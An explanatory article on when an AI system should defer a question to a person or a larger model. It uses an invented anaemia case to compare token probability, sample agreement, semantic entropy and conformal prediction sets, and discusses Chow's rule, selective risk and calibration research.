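# What an AI should do when its uncertainty signals disagree about deferring

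## The decision to defer, and four signals that can disagree

An AI system defers when it withholds its answer and passes the question to a person or another system. For example, an X-ray classifier may send unclear images to a radiologist, and a small language model may hand hard questions to a larger, more expensive one. The idea is far older than language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow analysed machines that may refuse to classify a pattern, and in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) he derived the best possible rule for refusing.

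To apply any such rule, a system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong. Language models provide several possible estimates, and on some questions one is high while another is low.

Take an invented case. A hospital assistant built on a language model receives a patient's blood results and has to name the vitamin deficiency behind the anaemia. The model's answer is "vitamin B12 deficiency". Four uncertainty signals come with it:

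- Point confidence is one number attached to one answer, either from the probabilities of the tokens (word pieces) in it or from the model's own statement of how sure it is. Here the exact string of words has probability 0.35. The rest of the probability goes to other wordings as well as to other answers.
- Sample agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Nine runs out of ten mean B12, and one means folate.
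- Semantic entropy measures how widely those runs spread over different meanings, whatever the wording. It comes to 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), on a scale that for ten runs goes from 0 to about 2.3.
- A conformal prediction set is a list of candidate answers whose construction makes it contain the right one at a chosen rate on average. The 95% set holds two answers, B12 and folate.

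The assistant must either answer the question or pass it to a doctor. The probability of 0.35 counts against answering, while the agreement in nine runs out of ten and the entropy both support it. The two-answer set also counts against answering, at least under the rule that *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) studies for two-label problems, which is to accept a prediction only when the set contains exactly one label.

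### Chow's rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the system's answer to this particular question is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $d$ the cost of deferring (the doctor's time, the delay). A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs $pL$ on average, while deferring costs $d$ whatever the truth turns out to be. Deferring is cheaper when

$$pL > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > d/L.$$

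This is Chow's rule. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the plain version, in which a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a fixed loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version where some mistakes are worse than others, and the system should abstain when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss for abstaining.

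Suppose a wrong answer about the anaemia is five times as bad as a call to the doctor, so the threshold $d/L$ is 0.2. If the answer has a 0.35 chance of being right, $p$ is 0.65 and the assistant should defer. If the chance is nine in ten, $p$ is 0.10 and it should answer. The rule is the same in both cases, but nothing so far shows that either 0.65 or 0.10 is a good estimate of $p$.

Under this rule, a conflict between signals changes the decision only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With two labels and a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.88 for one label leads to the same action as 0.96. If a wrong answer were twenty times as bad as a deferral, the threshold would drop to 0.05, and the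 anaemia question would go to the doctor under both readings.

### When whoever takes over can also be wrong

Chow's rule charges a flat price for deferring, as if the question were settled once it left the machine. Doctors make mistakes too. Let $q$ be the chance that whoever takes over gets this question wrong. Deferring now costs $d + qL$, and the system should defer only when

$$pL > d + qL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p - q > d/L.$$

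Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that in a cascade, where one model can pass questions to a second that takes more compute to run, the first should defer only if the gain in the chance of being right exceeds the penalty for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had treated the case with no such penalty, and showed how to train a classifier and its deferral rule together when the expert can be wrong.

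The extra term can reverse a decision. If the doctor errs on 5% of such questions, the assistant should defer when $p$ is above 0.25. If the doctor errs on half of them, the threshold rises to 0.70, and the assistant should answer even at the highest value of $p$ its signals suggest.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also work out when a system can rely on its own confidence alone. If $q$ is the same for every question, it shifts the threshold but doesn't change the order of the questions, so confidence suffices. Confidence can mislead when the successor is a specialist, excellent on some questions and close to guessing on others, because the questions on which the first model is least sure may be the ones on which its successor does worse. Deferring is also wasteful when noisy labels leave both models at chance, since the handover brings no benefit. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to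 Defer* (2026) identifies the questions to defer as those that are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Conformal sets have the same limitation as confidence. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, note that sending the cases with the largest sets to an expert doesn't guarantee that the expert will get them right.

The expert's error rate $q$ can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. On healthy cases, $q$ therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.28. With the cost ratio still at 0.2, the error probability above which the classifier should defer such a case rises from 0.37 to 0.48. A classifier with a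 40% chance of error should therefore defer in the early morning and answer in the late morning. Mou and colleagues let the rule depend on time, and their system estimates the expert's current reliability from recent cases in which it deferred and later learned whether the expert was right.

None of the four signals in the anaemia case carries any information about $q$. All of them describe the model.

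### Selective prediction

A deployed system applies one rule to a stream of questions. In selective prediction it answers only those on which a score passes a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities that describe the result. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers itself. The selective risk is the error rate among those:

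$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{questions answered}}.$$

A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the score is any good, the selective risk with it. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, "coverage" being this literature's word for the answer rate. (Conformal prediction uses the same word for a different quantity, the chance that a set contains the right answer, or set coverage.)

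*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports such a curve for Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, on English medical questions. The ranking uses the gap in probability between the two most likely options. The first row of figures below comes from that study, and the other two rows are calculated from it.

| Answer rate, most confident first | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
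|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0.098 | 0.217 | 0.308 | 0.386 | 0.439 |
| Error rate in the fifth of questions just added | 0.098 | 0.336 | 0.490 | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| Selective risk under a perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.299 | 0.439 |

Chow's rule judges each question separately, while selective risk is an average over all the questions answered, so the middle row matters for Chow's rule. A hospital that wanted a selective risk of 0.2 could let Qwen answer nearly 40% of the questions. One that applied a threshold of 0.2 to each question would let it answer far fewer, because about a third of the answers in the second fifth are wrong.

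The bottom row is the limit that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as a benchmark, a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Qwen is right on 56% of the questions, so a perfect ranking would let it answer 56% without error. The real curve is far from that, and the gains for other models are even smaller. The error rate of Jais, a model for Arabic and English, fell from 0.692 on all the Arabic questions to 0.543 on the fifth where it was most confident.

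It is hard to put a number on the harm of a missed diagnosis, so a hospital may prefer to set a tolerable error rate or the number of questions its doctors have time for. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy has the same form whether the designer fixes the penalty for abstaining, caps the selective risk and maximises the answer rate, or fixes a minimum answer rate and minimises the selective risk. In each case, the AI should rank the questions by expected loss, answer those below a cutoff and defer the rest. Only the cutoff differs, and ties at the cutoff may have to be broken at random. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true expected loss of each question, which nobody does in practice.

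### Ranking and calibration

Ordering the list and placing the cut require different properties in a signal. AUROC measures the ordering as the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely a system's stated probabilities match its accuracy. Of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right, about 80% should be right.

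A signal can separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without separating them. A score that puts the chance of error at 0.01 for every right answer and 0.02 for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but a system that defers above a threshold of 0.2 would never defer. A system that is wrong on a fifth of all questions and assigns each a 0.2 chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers.

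Real signals fall between these extremes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates stated confidence and sample agreement by AUROC because both may order answers well even when their scales are off. Stated confidence is often inflated or squeezed into a narrow range, and agreement over ten runs can move only in steps of 0.1. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had both worse scaling and worse ordering than calibrated token probabilities. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between claimed and observed accuracy) was 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the token probabilities, and its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75.

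Poor ranking and poor calibration need different repairs. Most recalibration methods stretch or compress the scale and, as Rabanser and Papernot show, rarely change the order of the scores, so they do little for a signal that ranks badly. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents three decision-making models, gives an example of good ranking with poor calibration. The largest model had a higher calibration error but was still the best of the three for deferral by threshold. With the least confident 20% of hard decisions removed, its accuracy was 94.72%, compared with 93.24% and 92.53% for the smaller two.

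Even a score that ranks questions well needs a threshold for deferring. AUROC can't help the designer choose one, because it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order. Designers usually use calibration data, which are held-out questions with known answers, to find the score at which errors become too frequent. *Chinese Decision* recommends setting thresholds on the application's own labelled data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats learning a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as three separate operations.

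Even with labelled data, an uncertainty score with a high AUROC may be unable to meet a strict limit on errors. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict threshold depends on the most confident answers. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. Its score ranks 180 of the 200 errors as more uncertain than every right answer, and the other 20 as less uncertain than every right answer. The AUROC is 0.90, which most people would call good. But any threshold that lets the system answer at all lets those 20 errors through first. Its selective risk is lowest when it also gives all 800 right answers, at 20 in 820, or 2.4%, so it cannot reach 1% without deferring on every question.

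In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, on biomedical questions. They found that scores based on entropy alone could not bring the error rate down to 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions. When they tuned a threshold to meet a strict error target on calibration data, the error rate on new questions was well above that target.

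### An invented record of 1,000 questions

Suppose the hospital has kept 1,000 past questions with known answers and set separate thresholds for token probability and sample agreement. A signal "warns" when it falls below its threshold and is "calm" otherwise. The counts, like the anaemia question, are invented.

| Signals | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both calm | 600 | 30 |
| Only token probability warns | 120 | 12 |
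| Only agreement warns | 80 | 32 |
| Both warn | 200 | 126 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 200 |

With its string probability of 0.35 and nine matching runs out of ten, the anaemia question belongs in the second row.

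## What token probability, stated confidence, sample agreement and semantic entropy measure

A language model gives a probability to every string of text it could write in reply to a question. Token probability, sample agreement and semantic entropy each reduce that distribution to one number. In the anaemia case, the probability of 0.35 and the nine matching runs out of ten describe the same distribution, though they seem to conflict. Stated confidence is instead the model's reply to a further question about how sure it is.

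### From the probability of a string to the probability of a meaning

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the sequence probability, the 0.35 of the anaemia case. No factor exceeds 1, so the product tends to shrink as an answer gets longer, and a full sentence usually scores lower than a short phrase with the same meaning. Many systems correct for this with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P(s \mid x)^{1/N}$. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use this length-normalized form as the token score in a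 comparison of 80 models.

Length normalization can change the decision to defer. If "vitamin B12 deficiency" takes five tokens, its sequence probability of 0.35 becomes a normalized score of 0.81. A ten-token sentence with the same sequence probability would score 0.90. If all three figures are read as chances of being right, the chances of error are 0.65, 0.19 and 0.10, and with a threshold of 0.2 only the first leads to a deferral. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use length normalization in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Length normalization also gives every token the same weight. If a model is certain of every token in a twenty-token answer except one, where "B12" and "folate" are equally likely, the sequence probability is 0.5 but the normalized score is 0.97.

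Sample agreement ignores wording. If $c$ is the set of all strings with the same meaning as the answer the system proposes to return, the share of matching runs is an estimate of

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy uses the probabilities of all the meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a procedure in three steps:

1. Sample a number of answers to the question, often ten.
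2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A second language model judges this for each pair, with the question in view, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

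The group probabilities can be calculated from the token probabilities of the sampled strings. Farquhar and colleagues also define a discrete version that counts the answers in each group instead, so it works for models whose token probabilities are hidden. They report that the two versions perform similarly.

In the anaemia case, suppose other wordings of B12 share 0.55 of the probability and folate has the remaining 0.10. The true agreement is then $0.35 + 0.55 = 0.90$, and the semantic entropy is $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33$. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over strings and falls to 0.33 over meanings.

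An answer's sequence probability can never exceed the probability of its meaning, because the string is only one way to express that meaning. Samples can therefore agree closely even when each string has a low probability. If a model has twenty equally likely wordings for a single answer, each has probability 0.05, while the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. A raw sequence probability of 0.9 means the true agreement is at least 0.9, so if the samples still scatter, the likely reasons are length normalization, a different sampling setting or chance.

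Reasoning models add one more cause. They write a long chain of reasoning $r$ before the final answer $a$, and the token probability of that answer is $P(a \mid r, x)$, which takes the chain for granted. After a page of argument that ends in B12, the token "B12" may have a probability of 0.99 even though another chain would have ended in folate. Fresh runs estimate the average over chains,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x).$$

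*On Calibration of Modern Language Models* finds that on mathematical problems, individual token probabilities can be highly saturated (clustered near 1), and that patterns across the whole reasoning trace are more reliable. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tests a method that recomputes only the answer tokens, with random parts of the network switched off, and acknowledges that this doesn't capture uncertainty over alternative reasoning chains.

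Semantic entropy also differs from the other two readings in that it measures the spread of sampled answers to a question, regardless of which answer is returned. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, take the returned answer from a separate run at a low-randomness setting. If that run produced "folate" and only one of ten samples agreed, with the other nine giving B12, the entropy would still be a low 0.33.

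### Stated confidence and P(True)

The simplest way to get a stated confidence is to ask the model for it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one reply. In *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), a study of clinical questions, the model answers first, then rates the finished question and answer in a second step. Other studies use words instead of a number. Tao and colleagues have a second model score hedges such as "probably" and "might".

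P(True) is a token probability, but like stated confidence, it comes from asking the model about its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "True".

A model's reported confidence doesn't have to match its distribution over answers. A model can answer B12 in all ten runs and put its confidence at 60%, or split evenly between B12 and folate and put it at 95%. A designer can link the two by showing the model several of its own samples before asking whether one of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that this improved P(True), which makes sense because the prompt then contains information about agreement.

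Hobelsberger and colleagues give an example of the same effect. On grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B (a small open model from Meta) stated an average confidence of 98.8% and was right 65.1% of the time. Its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.548. The researchers then sampled five answers and computed the majority answer's share of the total stated confidence. The AUROC rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on how they drew the samples. When nearly every stated confidence is close to 99%, this share is almost the same as plain sample agreement, so most of the gain probably came from sampling repeatedly.

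### When agreement and entropy rank questions differently

Agreement depends on the share of samples that give one answer, while entropy also depends on how the remaining samples are split among other answers. The table shows this for five possible splits of ten samples. Its third column gives another common measure of agreement, the share of all pairs of samples that match. Hobelsberger and colleagues use a graded version, the average similarity between pairs.

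| Split of ten samples | Share of the top answer | Share of matching pairs | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.23 |

The 5–5 split is the most uncertain when measured by the share of the top answer, but the 6–1–1–1–1 split is by far the most uncertain when measured by entropy. The share of matching pairs gives the same result as entropy here, so two systems described as measuring "agreement" can defer different questions from this set.

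Chow's rule favours the top share if each share equals the chance that the answer is right. The 5–5 question would then have a 0.5 chance of error and the 6–1–1–1–1 question a 0.4 chance, however the other four samples divided. A rule based on entropy would defer the 6–1–1–1–1 question first, even though it was less likely to be wrong. But the shares often don't match the chance of being right. Four different wrong-looking alternatives may be a sign that the model is guessing, in which case its most common answer has less than a 0.6 chance of being right. Testing a given model on questions with known answers is the only way to find out which kind of question it gets wrong more often.

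### What ten samples leave open

Ten samples give a rough estimate of the true agreement. If all ten match, the true agreement could still be as low as 0.74, because a model with that agreement produces ten matches in a row about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). For nine matches out of ten, as in the anaemia case, the same one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.61. Ruling out a true agreement below 0.80 with 95% confidence requires 14 matches out of 14. The stricter threshold of 0.05 means ruling out anything below 0.95, which requires 59 out of 59.

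Ten samples are still useful. A hospital can look up how often past answers with ten matches out of ten were wrong, and that error rate already includes the effect of chance in sampling. But ten samples distinguish less finely between questions, since those with a true agreement of 0.75 and 0.99 can both produce ten matches.

Entropy estimates from small samples are also too low on average. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with probability 0.80 and four others with probability 0.05 each. The true entropy is 0.78. Each rare answer has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and an answer that doesn't appear adds nothing to the estimate. Estimates from ten samples therefore average 0.57. For a question with just two answers, at 0.80 and 0.20, the true entropy is 0.50 and the average estimate is 0.44. The gap between the two questions shrinks from 0.28 to 0.13, so random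 variation in the samples can more easily reverse their order.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this bias on five open models and four sets of questions. They treated the entropy from 100 samples as the truth and found that the usual discrete estimate was too low on average at practical sample sizes. Their remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $k$ meanings appear in $n$ samples and $f_1$ of them appear only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the total number of meanings (the "semantic alphabet size") is

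$$\frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}.$$

For the 6–1–1–1–1 split, this gives $5 \times 10/6$, or about 8.3 meanings, five of which appear in the samples. For the 5–5 split, it gives two. The Chao-Shen estimator uses the estimated gap to correct the entropy. It raises the entropy of the 6–1–1–1–1 split from 1.23 to 1.84 and leaves that of the 5–5 split at 0.69, so the correction widens the disagreement between entropy and the top share. The entropy for the anaemia question rises from 0.33 to 0.53.

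McCabe and colleagues' own version estimates the number of meanings as the larger of the Good-Turing estimate and a count derived from the entailment scores between answers. It had the lowest error for all twenty combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, its mean squared error was 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for the ordinary ten-sample estimate. The estimated number of meanings alone was even better at flagging wrong answers. But the Good-Turing correction depends on answers that appear only once. When all ten samples match, there are none, so the Good-Turing estimate is one meaning and the corrected entropy stays at zero.

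### Clustering mistakes and temperature

The system has to determine which answers share a meaning before it can count meanings. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it was right on 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Some difficult cases have no clear solution. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a consistent answer as uncertain.

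The same could happen in the hospital. If seven runs say "vitamin B12 deficiency" and three say "vitamin B12 deficiency due to pernicious anaemia", strict two-way entailment gives a 7–3 split and an entropy of 0.61, although all ten runs name the same vitamin. Whether the split is a mistake depends on whether the doctor asked for the vitamin or the cause. McCabe and colleagues warn that the whole procedure may err in either direction, because such splits raise the entropy and missed meanings lower it. The difficulty largely disappears for questions with fixed options, where Testoni and Calixto group the samples by the option chosen.

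Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, each token's probability becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power $1/T$. If three one-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, their probabilities at temperature 0.5 are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Agreement on the top answer rises by 18 percentage points and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59, though the model and the question are the same.

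Kuhn and colleagues found that lower temperatures made the sampled answers more accurate, higher ones made them more diverse, and semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of the sampling made little difference. Hobelsberger and colleagues chose 0.7. A threshold or agreement figure obtained with one set of sampling settings, including temperature, can't be assumed to work with another.

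### Testing the signals against right answers

Even when measured exactly, these signals describe the model, which can assign a wrong answer high probability, repeat it across samples and state it confidently. How well each signal tracks correctness therefore has to be tested. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks with sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy over strings. They state that semantic entropy doesn't guarantee factuality, since it targets errors that change from run to run, not those a model learned from faulty data. Testoni and Calixto also found semantic entropy the strongest overall on 1,810 clinical questions in eleven specialties, while scores based on token probability mostly did poorly on both ranking and calibration.

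Hobelsberger and colleagues found a different order on trivia questions, where sequence probability reached an AUROC of 0.841 and similarity between samples reached 0.793. The two scores were evaluated on somewhat different sets of answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is plausible. A trivia answer is often a single name with few alternative wordings, so the probability of the string is close to the probability of the meaning, and it has no sampling error.

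### Why pretraining tends to calibrate and rewards tend to sharpen

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question and compared the share of samples with the most common meaning with how often that meaning was right. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models (language models that have only learned to predict text) were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters.

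One explanation for why a model's answer shares can match its accuracy starts from the training loss, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the text that came next. If a model's top answer made up 70% of its sampled answers but was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would reduce the loss. Training should find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. The link between calibration and the absence of these improvements is a theorem, while the claim that real training finds them all is a conjecture that the experiments support.

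Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often uses a different objective from pretraining. Suppose a group of patients have identical blood results, but 60% lack B12 and 40% lack folate. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If post-training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that keeps sampling in those proportions averages $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while one that always says B12 averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes sample agreement towards 1 and semantic entropy towards 0, while the accuracy of the B12 answer stays at 60%. If the model also settles on one wording, its token probability rises too. All three measures then indicate low uncertainty, so comparing them doesn't reveal the 40% chance of error.

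Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this sharpening in a real model. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards only final answers that pass an automatic check. On problems from a 2024 competition, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, the average gap where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also offer a proof that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on one chain of reasoning, but this is too strong, because any mixture of correct chains earns the same full reward. The reward allows the model to collapse onto one chain and gives it no incentive to keep several. This weaker result is enough to explain the trend.

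Calibration depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with a text-prediction loss, were better calibrated than the one further trained on preferences between pairs of answers, which was markedly miscalibrated. Reasoning before answering also disturbs calibration, sometimes causing underconfidence rather than overconfidence. When base models reasoned through maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. So at a sample agreement of 0.6, a base model may be right about 60% of the time when it answers directly and much more often when it reasons first.

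### How far post-training shifts the numbers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it raised the expected calibration error of the answer-letter probabilities by 13.1 points. The chat format that assistants use added another 2.7 points to that error. The table gives the error for the largest model tested from each family, with the chat format for the tuned versions.

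| Model | Letter probability, base | Letter probability, tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The errors for stated percentages are large partly because each model had to rate all four options in turn, including three wrong ones, whereas a deployed model rates only the answer it has chosen. Even so, tuning clearly made both kinds of confidence less reliable.

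Part of the excess confidence depends on whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's. Confidence in the model's "own" answer was higher by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". They propose presenting the answer as the user's whenever a system asks the model for its confidence. In their tests this lowered confidence for all six models, even though, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, post-training can also make models shift their confidence towards the user's beliefs.

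Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tuning. On a harder multiple-choice test, the tuned versions of Qwen3 had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the base versions, for token probability and for both kinds of stated confidence, and the reasoning mode improved both measures further. The two studies tested the same model family but measured token probability differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter directly, while Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning first, scored the length-normalized probability of the response and discarded replies in the wrong format. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it is likely to do badly under those conditions. The average token probability of a paragraph is also a poor estimate of the chance that its final letter is right. The evidence that tuning harms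 token calibration is therefore more convincing for models that answer directly, though Tao and colleagues' result shows that the harm needn't carry over to a different prompt and score.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a simple change of temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. A higher temperature spreads out a distribution that training has sharpened. It can't bring back an alternative whose probability has fallen to zero, so it works less well the more training has sharpened the distribution.

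Developers can train a model's stated confidence separately from its answers. Ma and colleagues reward answer tokens for being correct and confidence tokens for matching observed accuracy, which they measure partly by the success rate across a group of samples. On five maths benchmarks, this cut the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reward training. Such training doesn't always teach a model to recognise hard questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower.

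Some commercial models don't give designers token probabilities to recalibrate. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could not obtain them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and relied on stated confidence. It tested a prompt that stated the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", along with principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. On factual questions, the prompt reduced the calibration error of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence from 0.172 to 0.104, but it did not improve the choice of which questions to answer. With the answer rate held at 56%, 35.5% of the answers given were wrong under the new prompt, compared with 32.3% when the system chose questions by ranking the confidence the model stated without that prompt.

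## What a conformal prediction set guarantees, and what its size does not

Token probabilities, stated confidence and sample agreement can all be miscalibrated. Conformal prediction can still use almost any such score, together with calibration data, to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the method, which dates from the late 1990s. Deferral rules mostly use the size of the set, but the guarantee doesn't make size a reliable guide to the chance of error on a particular question.

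### Building the set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration data apart from the data that trained the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly a candidate answer $y$ fits a question $x$. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
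2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the $n$ calibration questions.
3. Choose an error level $\varepsilon$, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)$, rounded up. This is the threshold $t$.
4. For a new question, put every candidate with a score of at most $t$ into the set.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration questions and wants 95% sets. The threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.93, a candidate needs a probability of at least 0.07 to enter the set. The model gives B12 a probability of 0.90 and folate 0.10, after adding up the different wordings of each, so both enter. For 90% sets, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, a candidate needs a probability of at least 0.15, so the set holds only B12 and no longer gives a reason to defer, although the model and the patient are the same.

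### An average over questions

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging stream of patients satisfy this. Then

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the result through ranks. Under exchangeability, the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked among the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of landing in the first 95, in which case it is at most $t$. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a bad model's sets are larger than a good one's. If no scores tie, coverage exceeds the target of $1 - \varepsilon$ by at most $1/(n+1)$, which is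 one percentage point here.

The guaranteed rate is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of the hospital's questions are routine and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and their sets contain it 59% of the time. The overall rate is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95$, so the guarantee holds, yet the sets miss the right answer on 41% of the hard questions. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the rate for each question without assumptions about how the data arise. A designer can guarantee it for groups of questions chosen in advance, but this takes more calibration data.

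The gap can be large. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026) built 95% sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 1 minus the class probability as the score. When they grouped the photographs by set size, coverage in the worst group for one classifier was 20 percentage points off target. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so it must have been about 75% in that group.

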